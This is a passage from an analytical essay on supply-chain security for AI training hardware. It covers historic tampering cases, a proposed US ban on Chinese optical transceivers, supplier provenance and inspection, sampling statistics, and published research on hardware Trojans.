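The best-documented case of a supplier hiding a harmful function for a government is Crypto AG, a Swiss cipher-machine maker that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought in 1970. They hid their ownership behind a law firm in Liechtenstein. The company sold machines to more than 100 governments over the years. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF published the story in February 2020, drawing on the CIA's internal history.

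Some of the machines scrambled messages with a stream of characters that looked random and endless but repeated soon enough for the US National Security Agency's computers to work out the pattern. The machines otherwise did what customers had paid for, and the company sold stronger versions to friendly governments.

Several customers became suspicious. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months, but he did not know who owned his employer. Because the customers were governments, some with their own cryptographers, their long failure to find out whether their suspicions were right strongly supports the premises about hiding and detection.

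The case gives much less support for using country of origin as a guide to risk. The machines were Swiss, and Switzerland's neutrality helped to sell them. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known of the arrangement since 1993. The Soviet Union and China never became customers, apparently because they suspected that the company had ties to the West. Their suspicion was correct, and it was based on the company's relationships rather than its country.

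Crypto AG also sold cipher machines, and a flaw in one lets an attacker read the customer's secret messages without any further access. Few parts in a training cluster would be as useful to an attacker.

### The Supermicro report

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had planted tiny chips on server boards sold by Supermicro, an American company, while subcontractors in China were making the boards. The chips were allegedly connected to the boards' management controllers, and the alleged victims included Apple and Amazon. If the report was accurate, a product with an American brand had been tampered with in exactly the way that buyers of training hardware fear.

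Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story. Quinn, writing in the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk, recalls that the Department of Homeland Security said it had "no reason to doubt" them. An outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware on its boards. Bloomberg did not retract the story and published a longer one in 2021, based mostly on accounts from former officials and people the authorities had briefed.

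Nobody has publicly produced one of the chips described in the Supermicro story. Crypto AG's secret lasted, but its flaw was in the mathematics of a cipher, which is harder to spot than a physical chip. The Supermicro chips were supposedly on boards that had gone to nearly 30 companies, where any technician with an X-ray machine could have looked for them. Eight years without a specimen is therefore stronger evidence against the story than it would be in Crypto AG's case. The attack was technically possible, but the story is best not treated as evidence that such attacks have happened.

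If the story had been true, it would have supported a rule about where factories are, since an attacker inside a Chinese workshop could have altered an American company's boards without the company knowing. The Crypto AG case supports a rule about who owns the supplier. "Origin" can therefore mean either the factory's location or the supplier's ownership, and a buyer who checks only one is still exposed to risks from the other.

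### The draft ban on Chinese transceivers

On 4 August 2026 Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese optical transceiver models. Officials feared that Beijing could use the transceivers to steal data, install malware or disrupt service in American data centres. The proposal is a good test of the four premises because almost every large cluster needs optical transceivers and China dominates their production.

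Inside a rack, signals mostly travel through copper, which is cheap and uses little power. Copper blurs high-speed signals over longer distances, so the links between racks use glass fibre, with a transceiver at each end that usually plugs into a switch or a network adapter. A single cluster of NVIDIA's GB200 machines, the generation before the GB300, needs nearly 18,500 transceivers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026).

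Quinn describes how an optical module works. A digital signal processor (DSP) cleans up the electrical signal from the switch, and a laser sends it into the fibre as light. The laser is made with indium phosphide, which emits light far better than silicon does. At the far end, a photodetector turns the light back into a faint current, an amplifier strengthens it, and a second DSP recovers the data. A small microcontroller in each module sets the laser, controls the DSP and communicates with the switch. The FCC's main concern is the firmware that runs on this microcontroller.

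#### Reading the traffic

Cloud companies commonly encrypt traffic before it reaches the module. One method is MACsec, a standard for encrypting data on each link between two devices. The switch at one end encrypts the data and the switch at the other end decrypts it. The keys stay in the switches, so the two modules between them cannot decrypt the data they carry.

Cignal AI (2026), an optical-industry research firm, concludes that there is "no bona fide security risk", partly because a module has no management connection of its own to the outside world. Quinn reaches a similar view on spying and adds that Microsoft encrypts all Azure traffic within and between regions by default.

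Cignal AI reports only that the largest cloud companies specify MACsec "in many cases". An operator may leave the network between its GPUs unencrypted to save time and power, and the argument from encryption does not apply there. Even so, the module would be poorly suited to spying. A fast module carries 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second, which would fill even a megabyte of spare memory in its microcontroller in 10 microseconds. The attacker would then have to send the stolen data down the same fibre to another of the buyer's own switches and find a way to get it from there to the internet.

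The DSP handles every bit, so it is a better place to spy from than the microcontroller. But Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026), a market analysis of the proposed ban, reports that the leading Chinese module makers buy their high-speed DSPs from Broadcom and Marvell, both American companies.

The risk that a module could install malware in the switch is harder to dismiss. A switch reads a small memory in each module to identify the module and check how it is running. An altered module could return data designed to exploit a bug in the switch's software. Quinn points out that the bug would have to exist already, and that nobody has documented such an attack by a transceiver. This route still probably deserves more research than it gets, because a switch has the outside connections that a module lacks.

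#### Breaking the link

An altered microcontroller only has to turn off the laser or give the DSP bad settings to stop a link, and it could do this on a date set at the factory. Swarztrauber, a think-tank fellow and former FCC adviser, bases his case for a ban mainly on this risk in *The Hidden Supply-Chain Risk Inside America's AI Data Centers*. He stresses that the firmware can be updated after installation, so a module that is clean on delivery may be compromised later. But the update has to come through the buyer's own equipment, so the buyer has a chance to refuse it.

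An altered module could cut links much more easily than it could corrupt a model unnoticed, and a large training run can stall when only a few links fail. Corrupting the model is harder because network equipment checks each packet for errors and discards damaged ones, so crude interference would slow training without changing the numbers. A more sophisticated module might alter the data and change the error check to match, but MACsec would detect this because its check depends on a secret key.

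Operators routinely replace failed modules, so a few dozen extra failures would look like a bad batch, and the technician would fit spares. If the spares came from the same supplier with the same firmware, they could fail on the same day. A buyer who splits each group of links between two unrelated suppliers would lose about half the links and could continue at reduced speed, if the engineers had designed the network for it.

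There is no public example of such sabotage. Quinn notes that the FCC's July fact sheet warned that compromised components could "access, store, disrupt, and/or misroute" communications but cited no case. Sceptics add that sabotage would destroy the supplier's own business. Counterpoint Research estimates that overseas buyers, mostly big American cloud companies, account for more than 90% of Chinese makers' revenue from high-end modules. That gives the supplier a good reason to resist government pressure, but a government preparing for war might accept the loss of one company's exports.

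Swarztrauber also points to the Iranian drones that struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March. The strikes are evidence that hostile states see data centres as targets, but they also show that a state can disable one without spending years compromising a supplier.

### The price of exclusion

Estimates of China's market share vary with what analysts count. Counterpoint Research estimates that Chinese makers sell nearly two thirds of units worldwide and earn about 60% of revenue. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reported that two companies, Innolight and Eoptolink, have over 60% of the market for the fastest modules, those of 800 gigabits and above. Cignal AI put Innolight's sales at $2.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while Applied Optoelectronics, one of the American firms that supporters of a ban hope will expand, sold $81 million.

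Executives from American technology companies told White House officials that they could need up to a decade to comply with a ban, according to *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, CoreWeave and Cisco took part in the lobbying. Reuters got the claim from two anonymous people, and the companies had a strong incentive to give a long estimate.

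Observers with less at stake also expect a long wait, if not ten years. Counterpoint Research doubts that Western makers could absorb the Chinese volume within 12 to 24 months. Two network equipment vendors interviewed for Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* thought a rushed operation would take two to three years, and moving the whole supply chain perhaps five to ten. Ten years is therefore at the far end of a plausible range, and it is the estimate for a complete American industry. Factories in Malaysia or Thailand could sooner supply a buyer who only wants non-Chinese modules.

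The vendors also disagreed with their customers about price. Customers expected American-made equipment to cost 5–7% more, and manufacturers expected about 25%.

For a single buyer, the delay costs far more than the premium. Suppose a cluster needs 18,500 modules at $1,000 each, or $18.5 million in total. A 25% premium adds $4.6 million. If the whole cluster costs $500 million and is useful for five years, each idle month wastes $8.3 million, nearly twice the premium.

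Suppose hidden sabotage would idle the cluster for three months, at a cost of $25 million. If trusted modules are in stock, paying the premium makes financial sense when the buyer puts the chance of sabotage at a little under one in five or higher. If the buyer has to wait six months for them, the delay costs $50 million, so waiting isn't worthwhile even if sabotage is certain. These prices are invented, but the comparison explains why the same company might willingly pay for non-Chinese modules in 2030 and lobby against a ban in 2026.

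Sabotage in wartime could hit hundreds of data centres at once, including those that serve the military. The best reason for a government to set a rule, rather than leave the choice to buyers, is that no single buyer takes the others' losses into account. But a ban would also delay all buyers at once. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a lobby group, told Reuters that AI chips cloud companies had already bought could sit unused for lack of transceivers (ChinaTechNews, *EXCLUSIVE-Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data center tech*, 2026).

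Supporters reply that the FCC can manage the transition. Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026), a law firm's update from 25 November, reports that 71 companies had received exemptions under the existing bans on foreign drones, routers and similar goods, after an average wait of 24 days. Those companies promised $4.4 billion of investment and 4,700 American jobs, though they may not deliver them. Delays also matter more for AI training, where a missing part can leave a cluster worth hundreds of millions of dollars idle. Still, the exemptions suggest that a formal ban can be less strict in practice than it sounds.

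By contrast, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) estimated that the FCC's 2026 restrictions could cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the commission adopted its further proposals. CCIA wants rules to target identifiable threats instead of broad classes of products. The president of the Technology Policy Institute (2026), an American think tank, similarly criticized the router ban, arguing that the FCC had abandoned the more careful and better targeted process it used for Huawei and ZTE between 2019 and 2022.

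### Three ways to write the rule

As of late November, the FCC had still not announced a transceiver ban. Reuters reported on 18 November that the ban was moving forward, partly because of a spying scandal unrelated to transceivers, but that the administration could still shelve it. Steptoe's list of restricted categories a week later did not include transceivers. UDN's *美限制陸光通訊產業陰影下 陸光晶片巨頭年內四度擴產* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from around the end of the month, also described the ban as still in preparation.

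Nobody outside the government knows how it will define "new" or "Chinese." The market research firm TrendForce, in a note that I-Connect007 published, listed both definitions and any transition period as open questions. Officials have considered covering only modules that handle 3.2 terabits a second. Production of those will probably not pick up until 2028, so a ban with that threshold would not affect today's clusters and would give Western factories about two years to expand.

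The modules a buyer could order would depend on how "Chinese" is defined. Innolight sells outside China under the name TeraHop, and Chinese makers have been adding factories in South-East Asia. The FCC's recent category bans, such as the one on routers, use the Buy American test to decide what counts as foreign.

| How the rule defines the ban | Innolight module built in China | TeraHop module built in Malaysia | American company's module built in Malaysia |
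|---|---|---|---|
| By company | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| By production in China | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| By foreign production, as with routers | Banned | Banned | Banned unless exempt |

Innolight's engineers would presumably write the firmware for its modules wherever they were assembled, so moving assembly to Malaysia does little about hidden code. Cignal AI argues that companies can easily get around a rule based on location, while a rule that names a company applies wherever it manufactures. The foreign-production rule would also apply to American and allied manufacturers, and a vendor in the Fierce Network article said that nobody was making transceivers in the United States in any volume.

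Whichever version the FCC chooses, the ban would apply only to new models. Modules already in American data centres would stay in use, with whatever firmware they have, until operators replace them. The ban would therefore reduce the risk slowly at best, and a buyer worried about sabotage this year could not rely on it.

### Sabotage and supply cut-off

Most of the public argument about transceivers mixes the danger of secret sabotage, where a product contains something harmful that the buyer doesn't know about, with the danger of a supply cut-off, where the product is sound but the buyer can no longer get it. Swarztrauber warns of both in the same article. The vendors in the Fierce Network story suspected that the government's real concern was a cut-off, since stealing data through a transceiver is so difficult.

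The premises about hidden functions and detection do not apply to a supply cut-off, which a government can announce in an afternoon and enforce with only its own customs officers. Country of origin is the right guide to this risk, because the state where the factories are controls what leaves them. Washington and Beijing have both openly used export controls in recent years, whereas the evidence that states sabotage commercial data-centre hardware is mostly conjecture. An origin rule is therefore considerably better justified as protection against dependence than as protection against spying.

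Embargoes and sabotage also call for different defences. Suppose 2% of a cluster's 18,500 modules, or 370, fail each year. About 1,100 spares, costing about $1.1 million, would keep the cluster running through a three-year embargo. That stockpile would not supply a new cluster, so an embargo would mostly hurt companies that are still building. Spares from the same supplier are useless against sabotage because they carry the same firmware.

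A factory's location affects the risk of a supply cut-off but hardly affects the risk of hidden code. Beijing can stop modules made in Suzhou at the border. To cut off supply from Innolight's factories in Thailand, it would have to put pressure on the parent company or withhold parts and materials that the factories import.

Those materials are the weak point in the case for exclusion. Almost every module needs indium phosphide for its laser, including the Coherent and Lumentum modules that would replace Chinese ones. China refines roughly 70% of the world's indium, and AXT, an American company that makes indium phosphide wafers, produces them in China. Beijing has required export licences for indium phosphide since February 2025. *China squeezes InP supplies, jolting US-Taiwan optics chain* (Yang, June 2026) described the effect on American and Taiwanese companies, and *Inside the indium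 phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026) found supplies still very tight in late November.

American companies warned officials that China might answer a transceiver ban by stopping all indium phosphide exports. That would hurt Western module makers just when their customers had no other suppliers, so a ban meant to prevent a cut-off could cause one. Supporters could fairly answer that a country with this much leverage may use it anyway, and that every year of delay adds more Chinese modules to American networks. Swarztrauber cites Huawei, whose equipment the United States is still removing from rural networks under a $5 billion programme.

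Chinese module makers depend on foreign suppliers too. They need American DSPs and buy many of their best lasers from Lumentum, Coherent and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric. Cignal AI compares this mutual dependence to mutually assured destruction. It may not last, because Chinese laser makers are growing fast. UDN reported that one of them, Yuanjie, had announced its fourth expansion of 2026 and that its revenue for the first nine months had more than quadrupled from a year earlier. If Chinese companies can make all their own lasers by the end of the decade, Beijing will have less to lose from an embargo.

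A buyer can reduce its dependence on a single country without resolving the debate over espionage. Ordering from at least two countries helps, as does asking each module maker where its indium phosphide comes from. A contract with Coherent offers less security of supply if the wafers need a Chinese export licence.

### Evidence that would move each side

Sceptics about sabotage should change their minds if two independent laboratories examined the same suspect module and found the same hidden function. A report from one laboratory, or claims from anonymous officials, would leave the question about as unsettled as Bloomberg's 2018 report did. An authentic order from a Chinese agency to a hardware company would be nearly as persuasive as the two laboratories' findings, because it would provide an example instead of another argument about the wording of Article 7. A demonstration that an ordinary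 module could take over a widely used switch would also weaken the sceptics' case considerably, even if no one had ever used the technique.

Supporters would have less reason to worry if Innolight let outside engineers read its microcontroller's source code, compile it themselves and confirm that the result matched the code in modules bought at random. This would address the easiest route for tampering, though it would not rule out a hidden change to the microcontroller's circuits. Supporters would also have less reason to worry if an operator switched off every module from one supplier as a test and training continued at a tolerable speed, because sabotage of those modules would then be only a nuisance.

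The most useful evidence on the risk of a cut-off will probably emerge on its own. Beijing's decisions on indium phosphide licences indicate how far it is willing to go, and new wafer plants outside China would reduce the harm a refusal could do. If Coherent, Lumentum and their contract manufacturers can fill large orders by 2028 without Chinese wafers, the companies' estimate of a decade will look like a bargaining position. If they are still short of material then, a ban on Chinese modules would leave American buyers dependent on Beijing for a different part of the same product.

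## Choosing suppliers and checking what they deliver

A buyer who has ruled out some countries and companies still has to choose among the remaining suppliers and then check that they delivered what it ordered. Both tasks call for provenance, the documented history of who designed, made, assembled, programmed and handled a component. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson et al., 2022), a NIST guide to checking computers on arrival, includes in that history any changes to the device or its parts.

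Country of origin is a single legal answer, which for the GB300 rack from Mexico is Taiwan. The rack's provenance is its full history, including the foundry that made each GPU, the factory that soldered each tray, the technician who last loaded firmware and the warehouse that stored the crate. Two racks with the same country of origin have different provenance if someone opened one of them in transit.

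A provenance record consists of claims by the people who handled the goods, and a dishonest warehouse operator can produce a neat but false log. The record is most useful when the buyer can check it against something physical, such as a serial number or a seal.

### Deciding which parts deserve scrutiny

No buyer can examine everything in a cluster. *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022), NIST's general guide SP 800-161, recommends a criticality analysis, which means working out which parts would do the most damage if they failed or someone altered them. Those parts, at least, should get tamper protection, physical inspection and scanning for counterfeits.

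In a training cluster the rating depends more on a part's access than on its price. A buyer might rate the parts like this:

| Part | What an altered one could do | Rating | Checks worth paying for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller | Switch off a tray or try to replace its firmware | High | Firmware comparison on every unit, source-code review |
| Accelerator | Read the weights or change results | High | Security features in the contract, tests on a sample |
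| Network card with its own processors | Read or change unencrypted traffic | High | Firmware comparison on every unit |
| Optical transceiver | Cut a link | Medium | Two unrelated suppliers, spares |
| Cooling hose | Leak | Low | Ordinary quality inspection |

Engineers can also lower a rating by changing the design. Boyens and colleagues advise limiting the number, size and privileges of critical elements. If only two well-guarded machines can reach the management network, an altered controller can still switch off its own tray, but an outsider will have trouble sending it commands.

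### Suppliers and the companies behind them

Boyens and colleagues recommend judging all suppliers on the same core factors, so that the buyer can compare them with one another and over time. The buyer should finish the evaluation before awarding the contract, so that a bad result can still change the decision. The buyer should also keep an inventory of its direct suppliers, recording what each one provides, which projects use it and how critical those projects are.

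The direct supplier is often the best-known company in the chain. Suppose a developer orders racks from an American server brand. The brand hires a contract manufacturer, which buys boards from another factory, and that factory buys flash chips from a distributor. The developer has a contract only with the brand, although the flash chips will hold the firmware.

Boyens and colleagues therefore suggest researching fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. They also recommend flow-down, which requires a supplier to put the same security terms into its own subcontracts. If every company in the example complies, the factory can demand inspection records from the flash distributor. The developer still can't demand them directly and has to rely on three other companies to use their rights.

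A cluster needs replacement parts throughout its life, and they deserve the same care as the original order. Boyens and colleagues advise buying from the original manufacturer or its authorised distributors, especially when the manufacturer no longer supports the product, and covering the authenticity of parts in repair contracts. If a buyer inspects the first delivery closely but lets a repair firm source its own boards, an attacker still has an easy way to get tampered boards into the cluster.

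### Accelerator contracts under the SL5 draft

The most demanding public rules for these purchases are in the March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. Under the draft, a contract for accelerators has to specify six security features:

- a built-in root of trust with a unique identity key from the factory
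- memory that the accelerator can close to the server around it, even when an attacker controls the server
- encryption on the links between accelerators
- a check that the accelerator runs only authorised code
- attestation, a signed report of the firmware that the device has loaded
- physical protection against tampering, including for the compute cores, which have to handle data in readable form

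The buyer has to ask for these features before tapeout, when the designer sends the finished layout to the foundry. Adding a way to lock the memory after that means designing another chip. The task force behind the draft wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Hardware security features take years to develop, so chips for that date would need them in their designs roughly now.

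NVIDIA's current Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, does not meet all the requirements on the list. Thiergart and colleagues point out that its memory isolation depends on a protected area of the server's CPU, so the GPU cannot enforce it alone. Commercial security designs also do not aim to protect against physical attacks. A buyer of 500 GPUs cannot realistically get these designs changed. The few companies that buy hundreds of thousands might be able to, particularly if they asked for the same changes.

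For much of the rest, Thiergart and colleagues tell the reader to apply SP 800-161. They leave some large decisions to the buyer:

| Subject | What the SL5 draft adds to SP 800-161 | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator contracts | Six named features, agreed before tapeout | Whether anyone will sell such a chip in time |
| Acceptance tests | Tests of memory isolation, attestation and the rejection of unsigned firmware, on a sample of accelerators | How many to test and how to pick them |
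| Physical inspection | X-rays, material analysis and electrical testing as example methods | Which parts to inspect and how often |
| Diverse sources | Two encryption devices from different makers on each link between sites | Which other parts need a second supplier |
| Outside engineers | The same five-tier vetting scheme as the buyer's own staff | How to get a chip designer to agree |

These gaps are understandable in a version 0.1 that its writers expect to revise heavily. But one company could test three accelerators and another 3,000, and both would be following the draft. A later version should probably set a minimum sample size.

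### The shortage of accelerator makers

Accelerators are the most important part of a cluster and the hardest to buy from more than one supplier. NVIDIA supplies most of the accelerators in clusters outside China, and AMD sells the main alternative. Google and Amazon design their own chips, which customers mostly rent through the cloud. Splitting an order between NVIDIA and AMD gives a buyer two chip designs and two sets of firmware, but TSMC makes the leading chips for both companies, and the fast memory comes from the same three firms. The buyer's engineers also have to make their training code run well on both companies' chips, which can take months.

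Thiergart and colleagues accept that the market may not offer enough suppliers, and ask for other protective measures where it doesn't. They don't discuss whether a second accelerator supplier would make the weights safer, and it may well make them less safe.

The two encryption devices in their draft sit in series, so an attacker has to defeat both to read the traffic. If each maker has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are is 0.25%. Accelerators from two makers work side by side, and each kind holds readable weights, so an attacker needs only one compromised maker to steal them. With the same 5% chance for each maker, the chance that at least one is compromised is 9.75%.

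As with transceivers, a second supplier is much more useful against shutdown or sabotage. Engineers can also run the same calculation on both kinds of chip and compare the results to look for errors. A developer should therefore know which attack it fears most before paying for a second supplier.

### Interception in transit

In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published *No Place to Hide*, a book based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). In one of them, a 2010 report, an NSA manager described "supply-chain interdiction". NSA staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign targets and took them to a secret location, where they installed implants that would contact the agency once the equipment was running. They then repacked the boxes and sent them on. A photograph showed workers opening a box with the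 Cisco logo. One implant first made contact after several months.

This evidence is far stronger than the public evidence for the Supermicro story because it comes from the people who did the tampering. Neither the manufacturer's honesty nor its home country protected the customers. Cisco said it had not known, and its chief executive complained to President Obama. In 2015 Cisco's head of security said it had started shipping some sensitive orders to addresses unconnected with the customer, so that an interceptor would not know which box to open.

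A buyer can copy that idea by ordering through an intermediary, or can send its own drivers to collect the racks. Numbered seals also help if the factory sends photographs of them separately from the goods, but an intact seal is weak evidence that a skilled opponent has not opened the box. Testers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, defeated well over a hundred commercial seal designs, mostly within minutes. An agency with its own workshop for repacking boxes could presumably do the same.

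Intercepting shipments suits an attacker who needs to alter only a few machines, and one compromised management controller may be enough for a foothold. The buyer should compare the firmware on every machine with the maker's approved version, because checking only a few would probably miss an altered one. An extra chip soldered to the board may leave the firmware looking normal, and finding the chip takes photographs or X-rays of the board.

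### Counterfeits

Counterfeiters alter hardware to make a sale, but their changes can also weaken its security. In 2024 an American court sentenced Onur Aksoy, who ran a network of companies in New Jersey and Florida, to six and a half years in prison for selling fake Cisco equipment. According to the Justice Department, suppliers in China and Hong Kong had altered older, cheaper Cisco devices, some of them discarded, to look like new and more expensive models. They had also added parts to get round Cisco's authenticity checks. Some of the equipment ended up in hospitals, schools and military systems.

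In 2020 the Finnish security company F-Secure examined two counterfeit Cisco switches that had failed during a software update. It found that the counterfeiters had bypassed the checks on start-up software, the switches' main defence against altered firmware, but it found no backdoor. The owner had been using the switches without this protection and found out only because they failed.

Boyens and colleagues recommend keeping lists of approved bidders and manufacturers, which would have excluded most of Aksoy's shops. Operators are most tempted to buy outside those lists when parts are scarce. If a rack is sitting idle and a network card will take three months to arrive, an operator may find a reseller's offer hard to refuse.

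### Bills of materials and signed certificates

A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) is a list of the parts in a product, with details such as each part's maker and model number. In 2023 a task force led by CISA, the American cyber security agency, published a common format so that buyers could compare lists from different sellers. An HBOM helps a buyer find every server that contains a newly banned chip or a component with a known flaw, but it can't show that a delivered server matches the list.

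Boyens and colleagues want suppliers to sign software bills of materials, which list the components of a program. They also warn buyers against dropping vulnerability management or supplier assessments in the mistaken belief that a bill of materials replaces them.

A platform certificate is a signed list for one individual machine. It relies on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own cryptographic key, which gives the machine an identity that is hard to copy. Diamond and colleagues tested the method with laptops and servers from several makers, in a NIST project known as SP 1800-34. The details varied between makers, but the process worked roughly as follows:

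1. At the factory, software reads the details of the machine's parts, such as serial numbers, along with the identity of its TPM.
2. The maker puts these in a certificate and signs it.
3. When the machine arrives, the buyer's software checks the signature, then checks that the TPM is the one named in the certificate.
4. The software scans the parts now in the machine and reports any that differ from the list.

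Legitimate repairs would also cause a mismatch, so the team tried "delta" certificates, in which the owner signs a record of each change. These records link the factory's list to the machine's current parts. The owner has to protect the signing key, because anyone who stole it could approve a malicious swap as a repair.

To imitate a swapped component, the team gave one machine's software the parts file of another machine, and then the wrong certificate. Verification failed both times, as it should. The team also changed the hardware of a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and the monitoring system detected the change. An HP laptop locked itself when someone removed its cover, and stayed locked until an administrator released it.

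Diamond and colleagues say the tests of their prototype were not a red-team exercise, in which skilled people try to beat the defences. Rather than supply the wrong certificate, an attacker would probably fit an altered part that reports the original's serial number, and a scan of serial numbers would accept it. The project's disk drives had a stronger defence because each held its own key and signed a reply to a fresh challenge, which a part with only a copied serial number can't do. Diamond and colleagues expect newer standards to extend this kind of check to other components.

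The project included no accelerators. Until every important part in a rack can be authenticated with a cryptographic key, a certificate is good evidence against careless substitution and crude counterfeits, but weaker evidence against tampering by the NSA, which has opened and repacked Cisco shipments.

### How many units to test

Software can check the signatures and certificates on all 10,000 accelerators in an order. Some tests take hours of skilled work or destroy the chip, so the buyer can run them only on a sample, which may not include any chips that have a problem.

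Suppose the buyer picks 300 of the 10,000 at random. Each altered unit then has a 97% chance of escaping selection. If 100 units are altered, the chance that all of them escape is about 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 4.8%. The exact figure is 4.7%, because the buyer never picks the same unit twice. In general, with N units, K of them altered and n tested, the chance of missing them all is

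C(N − K, n) / C(N, n) ≈ (1 − n/N)^K

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

| Altered units among 10,000 | Chance that a random sample of 300 contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% |

The buyer would have to test 9,500 of the 10,000 accelerators to have a 95% chance of catching a single altered one. If testing destroys the chips and each chip costs $30,000, the sample of 300 costs $9 million. Testing 9,500 would cost $285 million and leave 500 accelerators for training.

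The calculation assumes that the test always recognises an altered unit. If the test succeeds only half the time, the chance of finding at least one of 100 altered units falls from 95% to about 78%. The calculation also assumes that the units are chosen at random. If the supplier sends the evaluation units, or the technician takes the 300 nearest crates, the percentages no longer apply. An attacker who knows which units the buyer will test can leave those unaltered.

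Sampling therefore works well for checking that a chip design has the promised features. If the memory isolation on an accelerator is faulty by design, every unit has the fault and a few tests will expose it. Sampling is also good at finding a large batch of counterfeits, but it is a poor defence against a spy who needs only one altered machine.

### Hidden circuits

A hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to a chip's circuits, is the hardest kind of tampering to find by inspection. In the 2013 paper *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni, Paar and Burleson described a Trojan that adds no circuits. They worked out how a foundry could make some existing transistors give a constant output by changing their dopants, the tiny amounts of impurities in the silicon that affect how a transistor behaves. The wiring and the shapes on the chip would stay the same.

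Becker and colleagues applied this to the published design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which programs can use to make secret keys. The generator should produce numbers with 128 bits of unpredictability, far too many possibilities to search. The Trojan could cut that to 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possibilities, which an ordinary computer can try quickly. The numbers still passed NIST's statistical tests for randomness. The generator's self-test compares a short checksum with an expected value, and an attacker could choose the Trojan's constants so that the checksum still matched. The researchers worked with layouts and simulation and did not manufacture an altered processor.

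In 2016 Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan manufactured a chip with a hidden backdoor, which they described in *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware*. They added a tiny capacitor, which stores electric charge, to an open-source processor. The capacitor gained a little charge each time a chosen wire switched, but the charge leaked away if the wire switched rarely. A program that switched the wire often enough filled the capacitor, and the circuit then gave that program full control of the processor. Ordinary benchmark programs never triggered the backdoor, so routine testing would have missed it.

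Neither study shows that anyone has done this to a product, and there is no publicly confirmed case of a foundry putting a Trojan into a commercial chip. But the studies show that passing functional tests is weak evidence against a Trojan, because its designer can choose a trigger that the tests never use.

#### Looking at the silicon

Inspectors can grind a chip down, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the images with the design. Puschner and colleagues tried this in 2023 on four chips, after a separate team had made small changes to the reference design files. They found 37 of the 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million circuit blocks. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features of the four.

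In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images to test whether better microscopes would solve the problem. Designers build chips largely from libraries of ready-made blocks called standard cells. The researchers averaged many pictures of each cell to remove noise, then compared cells of the same width that do different jobs. In all four libraries they found pairs that looked the same or nearly so, and the 28-nanometre library was markedly worse than the others.

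Most of these pairs had opposite functions. For example, a buffer passes a signal on unchanged and an inverter flips it, yet the two could look identical. Someone who altered the design file on its way to the foundry could swap one for the other, and the foundry would make the chip as usual. Dorschel and colleagues used such swaps to design a backdoor in Ibex, an open-source processor. The backdoor gives an ordinary program the highest privileges, and they could not see it in images like those from 2023.

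Other kinds of imaging might tell the pairs apart. Dorschel and colleagues note that some microscope techniques reveal dopants, but expect them to be costly and hard to apply to a whole chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) similarly says that microscopes can find the 2013 Trojan in theory, but only with extreme difficulty in practice. It cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, just above the transistors, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

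Some newer methods leave the chip intact. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) varied a chip's supply voltage while scanning it with a laser, which exposed dormant circuits without anyone having to guess the trigger. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) looked for Trojans in images of chips' magnetic fields. Both papers tested their methods on stand-ins, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure. An accelerator is much bigger, has far smaller features, and is packaged with stacks of memory, so success on these test chips may not carry over.

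#### What a buyer of accelerators can do

Puschner and colleagues could compare their images with the design files. NVIDIA does not give its layouts to customers, so a buyer can compare GPUs only with one another, and this would miss a Trojan present in all of them.

A foundry could also make tampering harder to detect by altering only part of a batch. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* gives the example of a foundry that uses a separate mask (the stencil for a layer of circuits) for a few chips in a batch meant for bank cards. Dissecting a handful of chips then proves little about the rest, for the reasons in the sampling table. But masks for the most advanced processes are very expensive, and the foundry would have to keep the second set secret from its own staff.

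A training company could reasonably leave silicon inspection to the chip designer or a government laboratory and spend its own money on firmware and boards, where tampering costs less and is easier to find. It can still ask the designer to leave look-alike cells out of security-critical designs, a precaution that Dorschel and colleagues recommend and expect to have little effect on chip area or speed. The request has to reach the designer before tapeout, and someone would first have to find out which cells look alike in the much finer processes that accelerators use.

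## How firmware signing works

Before running firmware, most modern accelerators check that the maker signed it, so an attacker can't get them to run new firmware just by swapping the flash chip on the board.

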